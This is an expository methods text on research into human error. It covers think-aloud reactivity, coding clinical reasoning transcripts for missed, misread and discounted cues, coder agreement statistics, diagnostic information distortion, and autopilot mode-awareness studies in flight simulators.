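Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, found that thinking aloud impaired graph comprehension, which they had little reason to expect. Sixty psychology students interpreted six line graphs, which stayed in front of them throughout, so they had little to remember. One group thought aloud. Another studied each graph in silence before explaining it and gave significantly more correct interpretations. Two more groups thought aloud, one with nobody else in the room and the other with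 a summary at the end, to test whether the experimenter's presence or the final explanation accounted for the difference. Both scored closer to the first group than to the silent one.

Each group had only 15 participants, and the only significant difference Ali and Peebles report is between the silent group and the ordinary think-aloud group. That is not enough to support their view that the result definitively proves speaking harmed performance. The result is still a warning for anyone studying how pilots or doctors read displays.

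Speech can also interfere with things that are hard to put into words. Ali and Peebles cite a 1990 experiment in which people who described a face were later worse at recognising it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Ericsson (2002) discusses this effect within think-aloud theory, which distinguishes describing something on request from freely voicing one's thoughts. The distinction is fair, but a radiologist thinking aloud about a faint shadow may well start to describe it.

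Thinking aloud could also make people less receptive to an interruption if it focuses their attention more closely on the main task (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013). In a study of missed alarms, thinking aloud could then cause some of the misses.

A researcher can check for these problems by including a large enough silent group. Suppose that 30% of 40 people who think aloud miss an alarm, compared with 20% of 40 who stay silent. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 29, so thinking aloud might have reduced the number of misses or more than doubled it. The lack of a significant difference would therefore be poor evidence that thinking aloud is harmless.

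The two groups can also have similar error rates but make different types of error. For example, speaking might help people remember a cue but make them less likely to notice it, so the total number of errors stays the same. The researcher should therefore compare where the two groups looked, how soon they looked at the cue and how long they took to respond, as well as their error rates.

### Reports during and after the task

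Concurrent and retrospective reports miss different parts of a person's thinking.

| Type of report | What it captures | What it loses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | Passing thoughts, in the order they occurred | Thoughts during fast or demanding moments; may slow or change the task |
| Retrospective | Some of the main conclusions, after a task done in silence | Early and passing thoughts; people may fill the gaps with guesses |
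| Retrospective, with gaze replay | More detail, linked to particular looks | Much of what people noticed at the time; they may invent reasons for their looks |

Russo and colleagues compared all three types. After some problems, students recalled their thoughts with only their answer in front of them. After others, they saw the original problem again, either on its own or with a replay of their eye movements.

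Students forgot much of their thinking when they had only their answer to prompt them. Their reports on the matrices fell from an average of 17.7 statements while thinking aloud to 4.6 afterwards, losing 82% of the statements about early steps but only 30% of those about final ones. Someone looking for the stage that failed would therefore be missing most of the evidence about the early stages.

Showing students the problem again created a different risk, that they would reconstruct their thoughts instead of remembering them. They made 13.3 statements about each addition problem afterwards, compared with 10.1 when they thought aloud. Russo and colleagues attribute the extra statements to reconstruction, since students who see the numbers again can work out what they must have done. That is probably right, but some of the statements may be real thoughts that the students had been too busy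 to say. There is no perfect record of their thinking to check either report against.

The gaze replay produced fuller reports, with 15.0 statements about each matrix, but only 1.2 of these were about what the student had seen, compared with 6.9 in the concurrent reports. Students recovered much of what they had worked out but little of what they had noticed, which is what a researcher most needs to identify a failure to register. This may be partly because they were told to explain why they had looked where they did, which invites the kind of theorising that, according to think-aloud theory, researchers should avoid prompting. A fairer test would be to replay the gaze and ask students only what they had been thinking.

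Working in silence doesn't remove reactivity either. Knowing that they would have to report their thoughts afterwards significantly changed students' accuracy or speed in some tasks. They may have tried harder, or memorised a few steps to have something to say.

A concurrent report is usually the best choice for a task such as reading a scan, provided that people who do the task silently perform similarly. An emergency that lasts a few seconds leaves little time to talk, so it is better to let the person respond in silence and ask what they were thinking as soon as it is over, before they learn the outcome.

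### Memory for one's own gaze

People's memory of where they looked can't replace an eye tracker. In a 2016 experiment by Võ and colleagues, people clicked on 12 places they thought they had looked at. They identified their own fixations no better than they guessed someone else's. Wu and Wolfe add that the clicks weren't random.

Nisbett and Wilson's test therefore applies to reports of gaze as well. People seem to infer where they looked from what is worth looking at. A driver who sincerely says "I definitely checked the right-hand side" may be describing what drivers normally do.

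Kok and colleagues highlighted where people were looking as they searched, but this only marginally improved their memory of where they had looked. Replaying the gaze recording after the task avoids relying on that memory, because the eye tracker has recorded where people looked and they only have to report what they were thinking. But people who see their gaze resting on a warning light may conclude that they must have noticed it, so before showing the replay, the researcher should ask whether they noticed the light.

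### What silence means

Suppose a doctor thinks aloud through a case and never mentions a high potassium result. They may have missed it, handled it automatically, or thought about it without saying so.

Ericsson and Simon review evidence that think-aloud reports are incomplete. People can't report information they never attended to, and they leave out steps that have become automatic. In one study from 1935, people solved a series of anagrams that all had the same arrangement of letters, and clearly used the pattern, but didn't report noticing it. People also tend to go quiet when a task becomes difficult, which is often when errors occur. Duncker and de Groot both observed that people often don't voice a thought that leads straight to an action. Duncker concluded that a protocol (the transcript of what someone said) is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

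Silence about a cue is stronger evidence that someone missed it when people usually mention the cues they register. Suppose that 50 of 100 doctors registered the potassium result, and that 60% of those 50 mentioned it. Then 30 doctors would mention it and 70 would not, including 20 who had registered it. A doctor who did not mention the result would therefore have a 29% chance of having registered it. If 90% of those who registered it mentioned it, that chance would fall to 9%. A researcher can estimate the mention rate from cases in which people clearly used the cue, although people may talk less in the cases they get wrong.

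Two further measures help separate the three explanations. Researchers can hide the result and immediately ask a question such as "What was the potassium?", and they can compare what people do with and without the cue.

| Why the cue went unmentioned | Answer to an immediate question | Behaviour with and without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The person missed it | Usually wrong | The same |
| The person handled it automatically | Often wrong | Different |
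| The person thought about it but didn't say so | Usually right | Often different |

A wrong answer to a question about a cue could mean that the person missed the cue, handled it automatically or had already forgotten it, and behaviour can change whether or not the person thought about the cue, so neither measure is enough alone. If the cue is a potassium result, the researcher should ask about it at the end of the case, among questions about other results, to avoid revealing that potassium matters.

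The behaviour can be something other than the final decision. Doctors who send the patient home in both versions of the case might still take longer, or look back at the results more often, when the potassium is high. The radiologists who looked slightly longer at nodules they didn't report showed this kind of difference. But these differences usually appear only in averages over many cases. They can show that doctors as a group respond to a cue they don't mention, but they rarely show why a particular doctor didn't mention it.

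## Coding clinical think-aloud reports for missed, misread and discounted cues

Clinical think-aloud reports can be long. In *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors* (2018), Surry, Torre and colleagues asked 14 doctors and medical students to explain their answers to 15 exam questions each, and the transcripts came to 58,760 words. Only a few words in a transcript may concern the critical cue. To find them and decide what the doctor made of the cue, analysts code the transcript, which means labelling parts of it from a fixed list.

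### From recording to codes

The work has six steps:

1. Transcribe the recording word for word, including hesitations, and note the time of each remark.
2. Split the transcript into segments of one thought each. "Her calf's swollen, could be a clot" makes two segments, an observation and an interpretation.
3. Mark every segment that mentions a critical cue.
4. Record whether the doctor gathered the cue, for example by asking a question or opening a test result.
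5. Code what the doctor took the cue to mean and which diagnosis they thought it supported.
6. Compare that interpretation with an expert reference.

A log of the doctor's requests is the best evidence for step 4, because doctors don't mention everything they read. The analyst should finish the expert reference before reading any transcripts, since a doctor's persuasive argument could otherwise change that reference.

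Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009), in *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, built such a reference for a case of chest pain. They searched published research for each cue's likelihood ratio, which compares how common a finding is in people with and without a disease. If 60% of people with the disease have the finding and 30% of people without it do, the ratio is 2. A cue counted as critical if its ratio was above 1.5 or below 0.67. They also had experts read the case one cue at a time and rate the possible diagnoses after each. Cues that shifted these ratings were added to the critical ones. The resulting table showed how each of nine critical cues affected the likelihood of a heart problem and of a muscle injury.

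They then gave each of the doctors' interpretations one of four codes. An interpretation was correct if it matched the table, a misinterpretation if it was the opposite of what the table showed, and an overinterpretation if the doctor saw a link that the table didn't contain. They used the fourth code, "no information gained", when a doctor couldn't use a cue to tell the two diagnoses apart although the table showed that the cue distinguished them.

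### One wrong diagnosis reached in three ways

Suppose a woman sees a doctor about a cough, a mild fever and breathlessness. She also has a swollen left calf, which could mean that a blood clot has formed in her leg and travelled to her lungs. The experts agree that a doctor who finds the swelling should test for a clot before sending her home. Three doctors see this case, and all diagnose a chest infection and prescribe antibiotics.

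| What the doctor says | What the log shows | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "Cough, bit of a temperature, some crackles on the right. That's a chest infection." | Didn't examine the legs | Missed (not gathered) |
| "Left calf's swollen. She's a runner, so she's pulled something. The cough and the temperature, that's a chest infection." | Examined the legs | Misread |
| "Left calf's swollen. Could be a clot, and it could have gone to the lung. But with a cough and a temperature, it'll be a chest infection." | Examined the legs | Discounted |

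The log shows that one doctor never examined the legs, but it doesn't show why. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* (2017) combined a log with students' stated reasoning to find such reasons. In one of its cases, students could identify an inflamed heart muscle only by opening an ultrasound of the heart. The paper distinguishes students who didn't know that they needed the scan, those who didn't realise it mattered for this patient, and those who settled on a different disease too early to consider one for which the scan was relevant. A lecture on heart scans would probably help only the first group.

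The doctor who blamed running may have thought of a clot and dismissed it without saying so, and the right code would then be "discounted". But the code describes the meaning the doctor stated. The doctor who mentioned the clot is easier to code, because they named the danger before deciding. They may be right that an infection is more likely, but they erred by giving the clot too little weight to justify a test.

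Coders need to treat each cue separately, or they will disagree about what counts as gathering. *Misdiagnosis of obstetrical cases and the clinical and cost consequences to patients*, which used written cases in the Philippines, sorts errors into failures to gather information and failures to draw the right conclusion from it. Failing to order a blood count for a pale patient falls into the second group, because the paleness should have prompted the test. Under the six steps above, the doctor failed to gather the blood count and also missed, misread or discounted the paleness.

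Coders should also read transcripts in which the diagnosis was right, for comparison. *Guessing right* found faulty reasoning behind 7% of medical students' correct diagnoses.

### Agreement between coders

When two people have coded the transcripts independently, percentage agreement is the simplest way to compare their codes, but it can look high by chance if one code is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

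κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the proportion of cases on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder used each code. In this invented example, two coders have labelled 100 mentions of critical cues.

| | Coder 2: correct | Coder 2: misread | Coder 2: discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: correct | 50 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
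| Coder 1: misread | 3 | 14 | 3 | 20 |
| Coder 1: discounted | 7 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 22 | 18 | 100 |

The two coders agreed on 73 of the 100 mentions (50 + 14 + 9), so p₀ is 0.73. Each coder chose "correct" 60% of the time, so by chance they would both choose it for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of mentions. Adding the chance agreement on "misread" (0.2 × 0.22) and "discounted" (0.2 × 0.18) gives a pₑ of 0.44. Kappa is therefore (0.73 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.52.

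That figure hides lower agreement on the discounted code, which matters most here. The first coder labelled 20 mentions as discounted, and the second agreed on only nine of them. If the researcher merges the other two codes and recalculates, the coders agree on 80% of mentions but kappa falls to 0.35. Researchers should therefore report a kappa for each code.

*Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm*, by Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, shows the same problem with hospital records. Four experts looked for faults in the care of 247 patients with breathlessness, and two experts independently reviewed each of 25 records. They agreed on whether the patient had come to harm in 88% of these records, but kappa was only 0.34. From these two figures, agreement expected by chance works out at about 82%, which is high because few patients came to harm. On whether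 the record contained any fault in reasoning, they agreed in 76% of records and kappa was 0.28. With so few records, the confidence interval for that kappa ran from 0 to 0.76.

In the chest-pain study, by contrast, Kostopoulou and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.80. Their coders only had to match a stated interpretation to a table, while Zwaan's experts had to judge a whole course of treatment. A high kappa doesn't make the codes right, because two coders who share a mistaken idea will agree.

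Surry and colleagues had three coders work as a group until they agreed on every code. Discussion can catch careless mistakes, but this method doesn't measure how often the coders would have agreed on their own.

### Chest pain in family practice

The patient in the chest-pain case was a 60-year-old former smoker whose pain began while he was lifting a washing machine. He thought he had pulled a muscle. Doctors who asked the right questions learned that the pain came on in the garden, stopped when he rested, was getting worse and had spread to his right arm. These cues suggested a heart problem, although tenderness between his ribs suggested a muscle injury. He could have had both, so a doctor who favoured the muscle injury still needed to investigate his heart.

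Of the 84 family doctors, 47 (56%) diagnosed only a muscle problem, and 45 of those sent the patient home with anti-inflammatory medication. These 45 gathered less information than the other 39, an average of 16 items compared with 20. Only 38% of them learned that the pain stopped with rest, compared with 74% of the others.

Kostopoulou and colleagues then interviewed 52 of the doctors, including 32 of those who had sent the patient home. They replayed each doctor's requests and asked why the doctor had made each one and what the doctor had learned from the answer. The table shows what happened to four cues among those 32 doctors. The first column is 32 minus the number of doctors who asked about the cue.

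| Cue | Didn't ask | Gained no information | Misinterpreted or overinterpreted | Interpreted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain when gardening | 10 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Pain stops at rest | 19 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Pain getting worse | 20 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Pain spreads to right arm | 8 | 7 | 16 | 1 |

The same wrong diagnosis therefore involved different failures for different cues. Most of these doctors never found out that the pain was getting worse or stopped at rest. Most asked whether it spread, but half of the 32 took the answer as evidence against a heart problem. This misreading looks like a gap in knowledge, because textbooks describe heart pain in the left arm, and even among the interviewed doctors who considered a heart problem, only six of the 16 who asked interpreted pain in the right arm correctly.

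The gardening cue is harder to classify. All the doctors knew that heart pain typically comes on with exertion, but many of those who sent the patient home didn't count gardening as exertion. One misread the cue, calling gardening "work at rest". Another discounted the cue, recognising that worsening pain could be a dangerous form of angina but then adding that it "didn't sound to me like a particularly severe, cardiac sort of pain". The code "no information gained" can cover both failures, so it would help to add a code for whether the doctor mentioned the link to heart disease.

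An "overinterpretation" code also doesn't prove that a doctor misread a cue. Eight doctors received this code because they linked the gardening pain to a muscle injury and the table had no such link. An empty cell means only that the evidence and the expert ratings hadn't established a link. Digging could easily worsen pain from a strained chest muscle.

The interviewed doctors who had sent the patient home interpreted 40% of critical cues correctly, compared with 76% for the others. The statistical tests treated these interpretations as independent, even though each doctor supplied about five, so the evidence for a difference is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest.

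The bigger weakness is that the reports were retrospective. Kostopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been justifying their decision, and a doctor who has just sent a patient home has a reason to describe the pain as muscular.

The chest-pain case was one of seven in a larger study, *Predictors of Diagnostic Accuracy and Safe Management in Difficult Diagnostic Problems* (Kostopoulou, Oudhoff and colleagues, 2008). In six of the seven cases, doctors who gathered more critical cues were more likely to diagnose correctly. One additional cue multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.3 to 7.5, depending on the case. Gathering cues probably helps, but the cause could also run the other way, since a doctor who already suspects the right disease knows what to ask. Years of experience made no detectable difference to accuracy, and trainees asked for more information than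 experienced doctors.

### Sorting errors by type of reasoning

Other researchers have coded the kind of reasoning that went wrong, without following a particular cue. In *Cognitive errors in diagnosis*, Kassirer and Kopelman (1989) classified the errors in 40 consecutive transcripts of problem-solving exercises by the step of diagnosis at which they occurred. Mark Graber and colleagues later reviewed 100 diagnostic errors using medical records and interviews. As *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis* describes, they divided the doctors' own contribution to these errors into faulty knowledge, faulty data collection and faulty synthesis.

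How often each type occurs depends heavily on the case. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (2023), doctors got 52 of 111 diagnoses wrong across five cases of hormone disorders. In one case, inadequate knowledge was the main cause, accounting for six of 13 errors. In another, premature closure (accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly) caused six of eight. The overall split between error types therefore reflects which five cases the researchers chose.

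Surry and colleagues tested whether such faults are more common when people get the answer wrong. Their participants were three medical students, five trainee doctors and six senior doctors. In each of three rounds, they answered five questions in silence and then talked through them. The coders identified 13 themes in three groups: cognitive biases, flaws in understanding, and other signs of trouble such as guessing. They found at least one theme in each of the 64 wrong answers, but also in 98 of the 146 right ones.

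| Each additional theme of this type | Odds ratio for a wrong answer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive biases | 1.73 | 1.23 to 2.44 |
| Flaws in understanding | 1.62 | 0.96 to 2.72 |
| Guessing or emotional reactions | 2.01 | 1.28 to 2.94 |

An odds ratio of 1.73 means that each additional kind of bias in a transcript was associated with 73% higher odds of a wrong answer. Surry and colleagues conclude that these biases are more likely to be weaknesses than useful shortcuts. They are more cautious about flaws in understanding because the result for those flaws wasn't statistically significant.

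The raw counts suggest a larger role for knowledge. Coders found a flaw in understanding in 94% of the wrong answers and 47% of the right ones, and a cognitive bias in 86% and 47%. The odds ratios describe the effect of each *additional* kind of flaw, so they could be modest even if having any flaw at all matters a great deal. The sample is too small to settle whether bias or ignorance does more harm. Educators interviewed at two British universities for *Teaching clinical reasoning in medical education* (2026) blamed both, but the interviews collected opinions and didn't measure errors.

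Researchers need to define the critical cue first, because participants can miss or misread information and still answer correctly. The coders found that participants had missed, misread or invented information in 21 transcripts, but the answer was right in 17 of these, presumably because the information often wasn't needed. While explaining an answer, one participant noticed for the first time that the patient was taking a drug to prevent a certain lung infection. "I didn't even notice that," they said, adding that they would probably have changed their answer. This is good evidence of a missed cue, but it also shows that the participant was rereading the question as well as recalling earlier thoughts.

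Codes can also describe how people examine an image. In an experiment with X-rays of children's elbows, seven medical students and four doctors with radiology training thought aloud through 191 readings. The coder identified four processes: recognising the diagnosis at a glance, searching deliberately, applying a rule and recalling an earlier case. The doctors used the first three more often than the students. They also diagnosed 73% of their cases correctly, compared with 36% for the students, though the doctors' cases were harder overall. The coder didn't know who was speaking or whether they were right, which guards against hindsight bias. But the codes don't show which cue a student missed, so researchers can't use them to find the stage at which an individual error arose.

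### Measuring discounting from ratings

Researchers can also measure discounting without relying on doctors' explanations. They ask doctors to rate each cue, as soon as it arrives, on how strongly it supports a diagnosis. They then compare these ratings with ratings of the same cues in a neutral context, where doctors haven't had the chance to favour a diagnosis. Psychologists call the difference "information distortion".

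In *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012) gave 102 doctors three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. Each case opened with information that favoured one diagnosis. The doctors then rated several cues that favoured neither, and updated their belief about the diagnosis after each cue. Another 36 doctors rated all the cues in random order, outside the cases, to provide the neutral ratings.

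The doctors in the main group shifted their ratings towards the diagnosis they already favoured, and those with stronger beliefs shifted further. On a 21-point scale, the average shift was 1.04 points for doctors with over ten years in practice and 1.78 for the rest. In the third case, the doctors also saw cues that contradicted the opening information. Of those who had initially leaned towards the diagnosis that information was meant to suggest, 56% kept it. Doctors who distorted their ratings more were more likely to keep it, but the association could be very weak (odds ratio 1.4, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79).

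A single scale can't show whether doctors exaggerated the support for their favoured diagnosis or played down the support for its rival. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians’ diagnostic judgments*, therefore used a separate 11-point scale for each diagnosis:

distortion towards the favoured diagnosis = rating in the case − neutral rating

distortion against the rival = neutral rating − rating in the case

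Suppose that a doctor favours a diagnosis of muscle injury and learns that the pain stops at rest. In the neutral context, doctors rate this cue an average of 7 as support for a heart problem and 4 as support for a muscle injury. This doctor rates it 5 and 4.5. The distortion is 0.5 points towards the muscle injury and 2 points against the heart problem, and only the second figure measures discounting.

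Nurek and colleagues' first experiment had 96 doctors in the main group and 43 in the neutral group. They found hardly any distortion towards the favoured diagnosis (0.22 points, confidence interval −0.23 to 0.66), but distortion against the rival diagnosis was 1.11 points (0.70 to 1.52). On average, then, doctors distorted the evidence mostly by discounting support for the rival.

In the second experiment, 85 doctors rated the cues in both contexts, a month apart, with similar results. This design is particularly useful for identifying which stage failed. If a doctor treats relief at rest as a sign of heart trouble in the neutral context but gives it little weight in the case, the doctor evidently knows what the cue can mean.

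The method is much better at detecting discounting in a group than in one doctor. In the first experiment, the neutral ratings had an average standard deviation of 2.07 points, about twice the distortion. If those ratings follow a normal distribution, about 31% of doctors with no favoured diagnosis would rate a cue at least one point below average. A single low rating is therefore weak evidence that a doctor discounted the cue. Comparing the rating with the same doctor's neutral rating removes the effect of stable differences between doctors, but a doctor's ratings also vary from one month to the next.

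Although these doctors distorted cues, they usually didn't stay with their first diagnosis. In the third case, all of them eventually saw the same evidence in one of two orders, because the cues that contradicted the opening information for one group were the opening information for the other. At the end of the first experiment, 33% favoured the diagnosis suggested at the start and 54% favoured its rival, and in the second the figures were 35% and 54%. The latest cues seem to have influenced the doctors more than the earliest ones.

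In a later experiment, *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016) gave 148 family doctors one of two cases in which the doctors couldn't rule out a rare but serious disease, and let them choose which cues to see. Doctors who initially chose the common, harmless diagnosis were more likely to end with it (odds ratio 4.78), and distortion statistically accounted for the whole link. The number of cues gathered didn't differ between doctors who reached the harmless diagnosis and those who reached the serious one. This suggests that the problem lay in how they interpreted the cues, but the two groups may have opened different cues. The researchers also didn't assign distortion at random, so something else, such as a doctor's knowledge of the rare disease, could have affected both the ratings and the diagnosis.

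"Distortion" may also be too harsh a word for some of these shifts, because a cue can legitimately mean something different once a doctor knows more about the patient. For example, a swollen calf is weaker evidence of a clot in someone who injured that calf yesterday. The doctors who gave the neutral ratings knew little more than the imaginary patient's age, sex and main complaint, so they couldn't make such adjustments. To separate sensible adjustment from distortion, researchers could ask experts how much each cue's meaning should change given the earlier ones, and measure distortion as the difference from that amount.

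### Written cases and real patients

A doctor who reads "the patient looks pale" in a written case doesn't have to notice the paleness, so written cases are poor at revealing failures to register a cue. Exam questions can also cause errors. One of Surry's participants rejected a type of dementia partly because "I had already used that answer" for another question.

An actor playing a patient makes the task more realistic. In *Challenges in mitigating context specificity in clinical reasoning*, Konopasky, Durning and colleagues had 39 doctors examine an actor who portrayed a patient with unstable angina and suggested that the problem was acid reflux. The doctors thought aloud afterwards while watching a video of the consultation, so their speech couldn't disturb the consultation itself. With this method, the researcher controls the cues, and the patient's suggestion adds social pressure. However,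 because the doctors think aloud afterwards, the method has the weaknesses of retrospective reports.

Using real patient records avoids the need for artificial cases, but the records can be incomplete. Zwaan and colleagues interviewed the treating doctors about faults that experts had found in their records. For 12% of the faults the researchers could classify, the doctor said they had done the test or examination but hadn't written it down. An analyst with only the record would have counted these as missed cues. However, some of the doctors may have said this to protect themselves, and the record can't show which ones did.

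It makes sense to start looking for the failed stage with written cases, where a log records exactly what information the doctor gathered. Researchers can then use actors playing patients to check whether the same failures occur when doctors have to notice the cues themselves.

### Labels that depend on the analyst

Hindsight bias can affect these labels too. Surry and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which judges identified more cognitive biases in a case when its outcome suggested an error. "Anchoring", which means fixing on an early impression, is especially easy to apply in hindsight, because a doctor who sticks with a first impression that turns out to be right may simply look decisive.

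Surry and colleagues tried to prevent this by using questions with a known answer and hiding the participants' scores from two of the three coders. This protection was incomplete, because participants often stated their answers aloud and the coders, who were practising doctors, could tell which were wrong. Still, the coders didn't simply attach bias labels to errors, since 15 of the 20 transcripts in which they found premature closure had the right answer.

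Analysts can also build their own theory into a label. One participant remembered people always saying to treat for a particular bacterium, and the coders called this availability bias, the tendency to favour whatever comes easily to mind. Someone with a different theory could call it a rule learned from colleagues. Surry and colleagues accept that some of their "biases" may be gaps in knowledge.

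Coders can avoid much of this dispute by recording what the doctor did with each cue. Two analysts with opposing theories of bias can agree that a doctor examined the calf, called the swelling a strain and did not use it to support any diagnosis, even if they disagree about why. Theory still influences the codes through the expert reference, so researchers should publish that reference with the codes and check whether the main result holds without the cues on which experts disagreed.

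### Using a language model as a coder

A language model can apply the same codes to hundreds of transcripts, so coding correct diagnoses as well as errors would take less work. Researchers should test the model as they would a new human coder, on transcripts that people have already coded independently and that were not used to write the model's instructions. They can then compare the model's kappa with each person to the kappa between the people.

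Percentage agreement would be especially misleading here because discounted cues are rare. If human coders label ten of 200 mentions as discounted, a model that never uses that label will agree with them on 95% of mentions, but its kappa will be 0 and it will miss all ten cases the researcher wanted to find.

A model with extensive medical knowledge might also add a link the doctor never made. If a doctor says only that the calf is swollen, the model may code the remark as a suspected clot, because swelling there often suggests one. To guard against this, researchers can have the model quote the words that justify each code, use a simple program to check that the quote appears in the transcript, and have a person check that it supports the code. They should also remove the outcome from the transcript first, as they would for a human coder. Agreement between two runs of the model doesn't replace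 a comparison with human coders, because the model may make the same mistake both times.

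## Combining gaze, speech, actions and knowledge checks in the cockpit

The clinical studies relied mostly on what doctors said and which information they asked for, while the driving studies relied mostly on gaze and memory. In a flight simulator, researchers can record gaze, speech and control actions during the same event and then test whether the pilot knew what the cue meant.

### Why a wrong autopilot mode is a useful cue

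An airliner's autopilot has many modes, or ways of controlling the aircraft. One mode might hold the current altitude, while another follows the descent stored in the flight computer. The flight mode display, a row of short labels at the top of the main flight display, shows which modes are active.

Pilots need some knowledge to read the labels on the primary flight display. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) describes how a Boeing 777 pilot finds out what is controlling the airspeed. The pilot first reads the label for the automatic throttle, which can be engaged without controlling the speed. If it isn't controlling the speed, the pilot has to work out whether the label for pitch (the angle of the nose) shows a mode that does, and then check that the autopilot is on.

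A label that is wrong for the situation makes a good critical cue. It appears in a fixed place at a known time, and it is too small to read easily from the corner of the eye. The correct response is usually specific, such as selecting another mode. The consequences may take several minutes to appear, so the researcher can observe the pilot before the outcome reveals the problem.

Mode errors can begin at different stages. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing research in which 30–40% of mode changes went undetected, although a green box briefly appears around each new label. The same research found that some pilots wrongly assumed every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the flight plan. Those pilots could read the label correctly and still not expect what the aircraft did next.

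### The 2007 simulator study

In 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published a study that combined gaze, behaviour and a test of knowledge. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers, all Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator, with an experimenter acting as the other pilot. After the flight, the researchers tested how well each pilot understood the automation.

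Three times during the flight, the researchers displayed a false label naming a mode that wouldn't normally appear at that point. Sarter (2024) reports in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* that 10 to 12 of the 20 pilots fixated on the mode display each time. Only one of them, early in the descent, noticed that the mode was wrong.

For each false label, the remaining eight to ten pilots had no recorded fixation, so they probably failed to look. The stage at which the other pilots failed is harder to identify. Sarter says that they fixated the labels without expressing surprise or confusion and without intervening, which is weaker evidence than a wrong answer to a direct question. The false labels also had no effect on how the aircraft flew, so a pilot who noticed one could have checked the altitude and speed, found nothing wrong and said nothing.

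Pilots relied heavily on such checks. They spent only 2.5% of their time looking at the mode display and preferred the instruments that show what the aircraft is doing. Still, it is unlikely that nearly all the pilots who looked noticed a wrong label and said nothing, so most of these failures probably arose in registering or understanding the label.

### The missed descent

Another event in the same flight provides better evidence, because the mode was real and had consequences. The pilots had to enter a new cruising altitude, and the autopilot then switched to VNAV ALT mode (VNAV stands for vertical navigation). In this mode, the aircraft doesn't start descending at the planned point, the top of descent, unless the pilot takes an extra step. To descend on time, the pilots needed a different mode, VNAV PTH.

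According to Mumaw and Billman, four of the 20 pilots made sure they had VNAV PTH before the top of descent. Nine of the other 16 fixated on the VNAV ALT label but didn't change the mode. That leaves seven with no recorded fixation on it.

Those seven most likely didn't look at the label, although the tracker could have missed a glance. A gap in knowledge may explain why. Mumaw describes monitoring as closely tied to what pilots know about the system. A pilot who doesn't know that a new cruising altitude changes the mode has little reason to check the label.

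The nine pilots got past the first stage, but their gaze doesn't show what went wrong next. They may have looked at the label without registering it, read it without realising what it meant for the descent, or realised and then forgotten. With only 16 failures, the nine-to-seven split is also only a rough estimate.

Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and didn't understand why it had stayed level. A surprised pilot had expected the descent to begin and so hadn't knowingly chosen to stay at altitude, which makes a failure at the weighing stage unlikely. Surprise doesn't help distinguish between the earlier stages, because a pilot who never looked at the label would be just as surprised as one who misunderstood it. Lasting confusion is more informative, because a pilot who looks back at the label and still can't explain why the aircraft is level probably doesn't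 know what the mode does.

The researchers also asked the pilots how each vertical navigation mode behaves. A wrong answer about VNAV ALT is good evidence that the pilot wouldn't have understood the label even if they had noticed it. A right answer is weaker evidence of what the pilot knew during the flight, because the test came afterward and the pilot may have learned how the mode behaves by watching the aircraft fail to descend.

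The five invented pilots in this table show how the evidence combines. All of them leave the aircraft in VNAV ALT and are surprised when it stays level.

| Pilot | Fixated the label | Remark before the top of descent | Later answer about VNAV ALT | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | "VNAV ALT, so it'll start down by itself" | Wrong | Understood or projected forward |
| B | Yes | None | Wrong | Registered, understood or projected forward |
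| C | Yes | None | Right | Any stage from registered to retained |
| D | No | None | Right | Probably looked at |
| E | No | None | Wrong | Probably looked at, but a look might not have helped |

Even pilot A's error could belong to either of two stages, because understanding an autopilot mode largely means knowing what the aircraft will do next. Pilot E would need two remedies, because a more visible label would get this pilot to look at it but not to understand it.

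Each of the nine real pilots could resemble A, B or C. Mumaw and Billman say that "many" pilots expressed surprise, but not how many of those pilots had looked at the label. They also leave open whether the nine were unaware of the mode or didn't understand it. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens concluded from the whole study that both problems occur. Pilots often failed to notice automatic mode changes, and in other cases didn't process the labels deeply enough to understand what the aircraft would do.

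### What to measure besides gaze

Mumaw and Billman wrote their paper because trainers were turning to eye tracking as a primary tool for judging how well pilots monitor their instruments. They argue that gaze alone can't establish awareness, because people can look at something without attending to it and attend to it without understanding it. For example, a pilot may be looking at a display while trying to understand a complicated radio instruction. Before the crash of Spanair flight 5022, a visual check of the flaps didn't reveal that they were set incorrectly for take-off.

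A pilot can also be unaware of something much more obvious than a label. In several accidents, including Tatarstan flight 363, a pilot who was probably disoriented kept pushing the nose down until the aircraft hit the ground. In some of these accidents, a spoken "terrain" alarm sounded for as long as ten seconds without any change in the pilot's actions. A gaze recording wouldn't have shown that the pilot failed to notice the alarm.

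Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining gaze with other measures, each of which has its own weaknesses.

| Measure | What a good result supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Control actions | The pilot handled the cue correctly at every stage | The pilot acted from habit |
| The aircraft's path | The pilot managed the situation, in cases where several actions would work | The aircraft stayed on course by luck |
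| Remarks to the crew or air traffic control | The pilot registered the cue, and perhaps understood it | The pilot repeated what someone else said |
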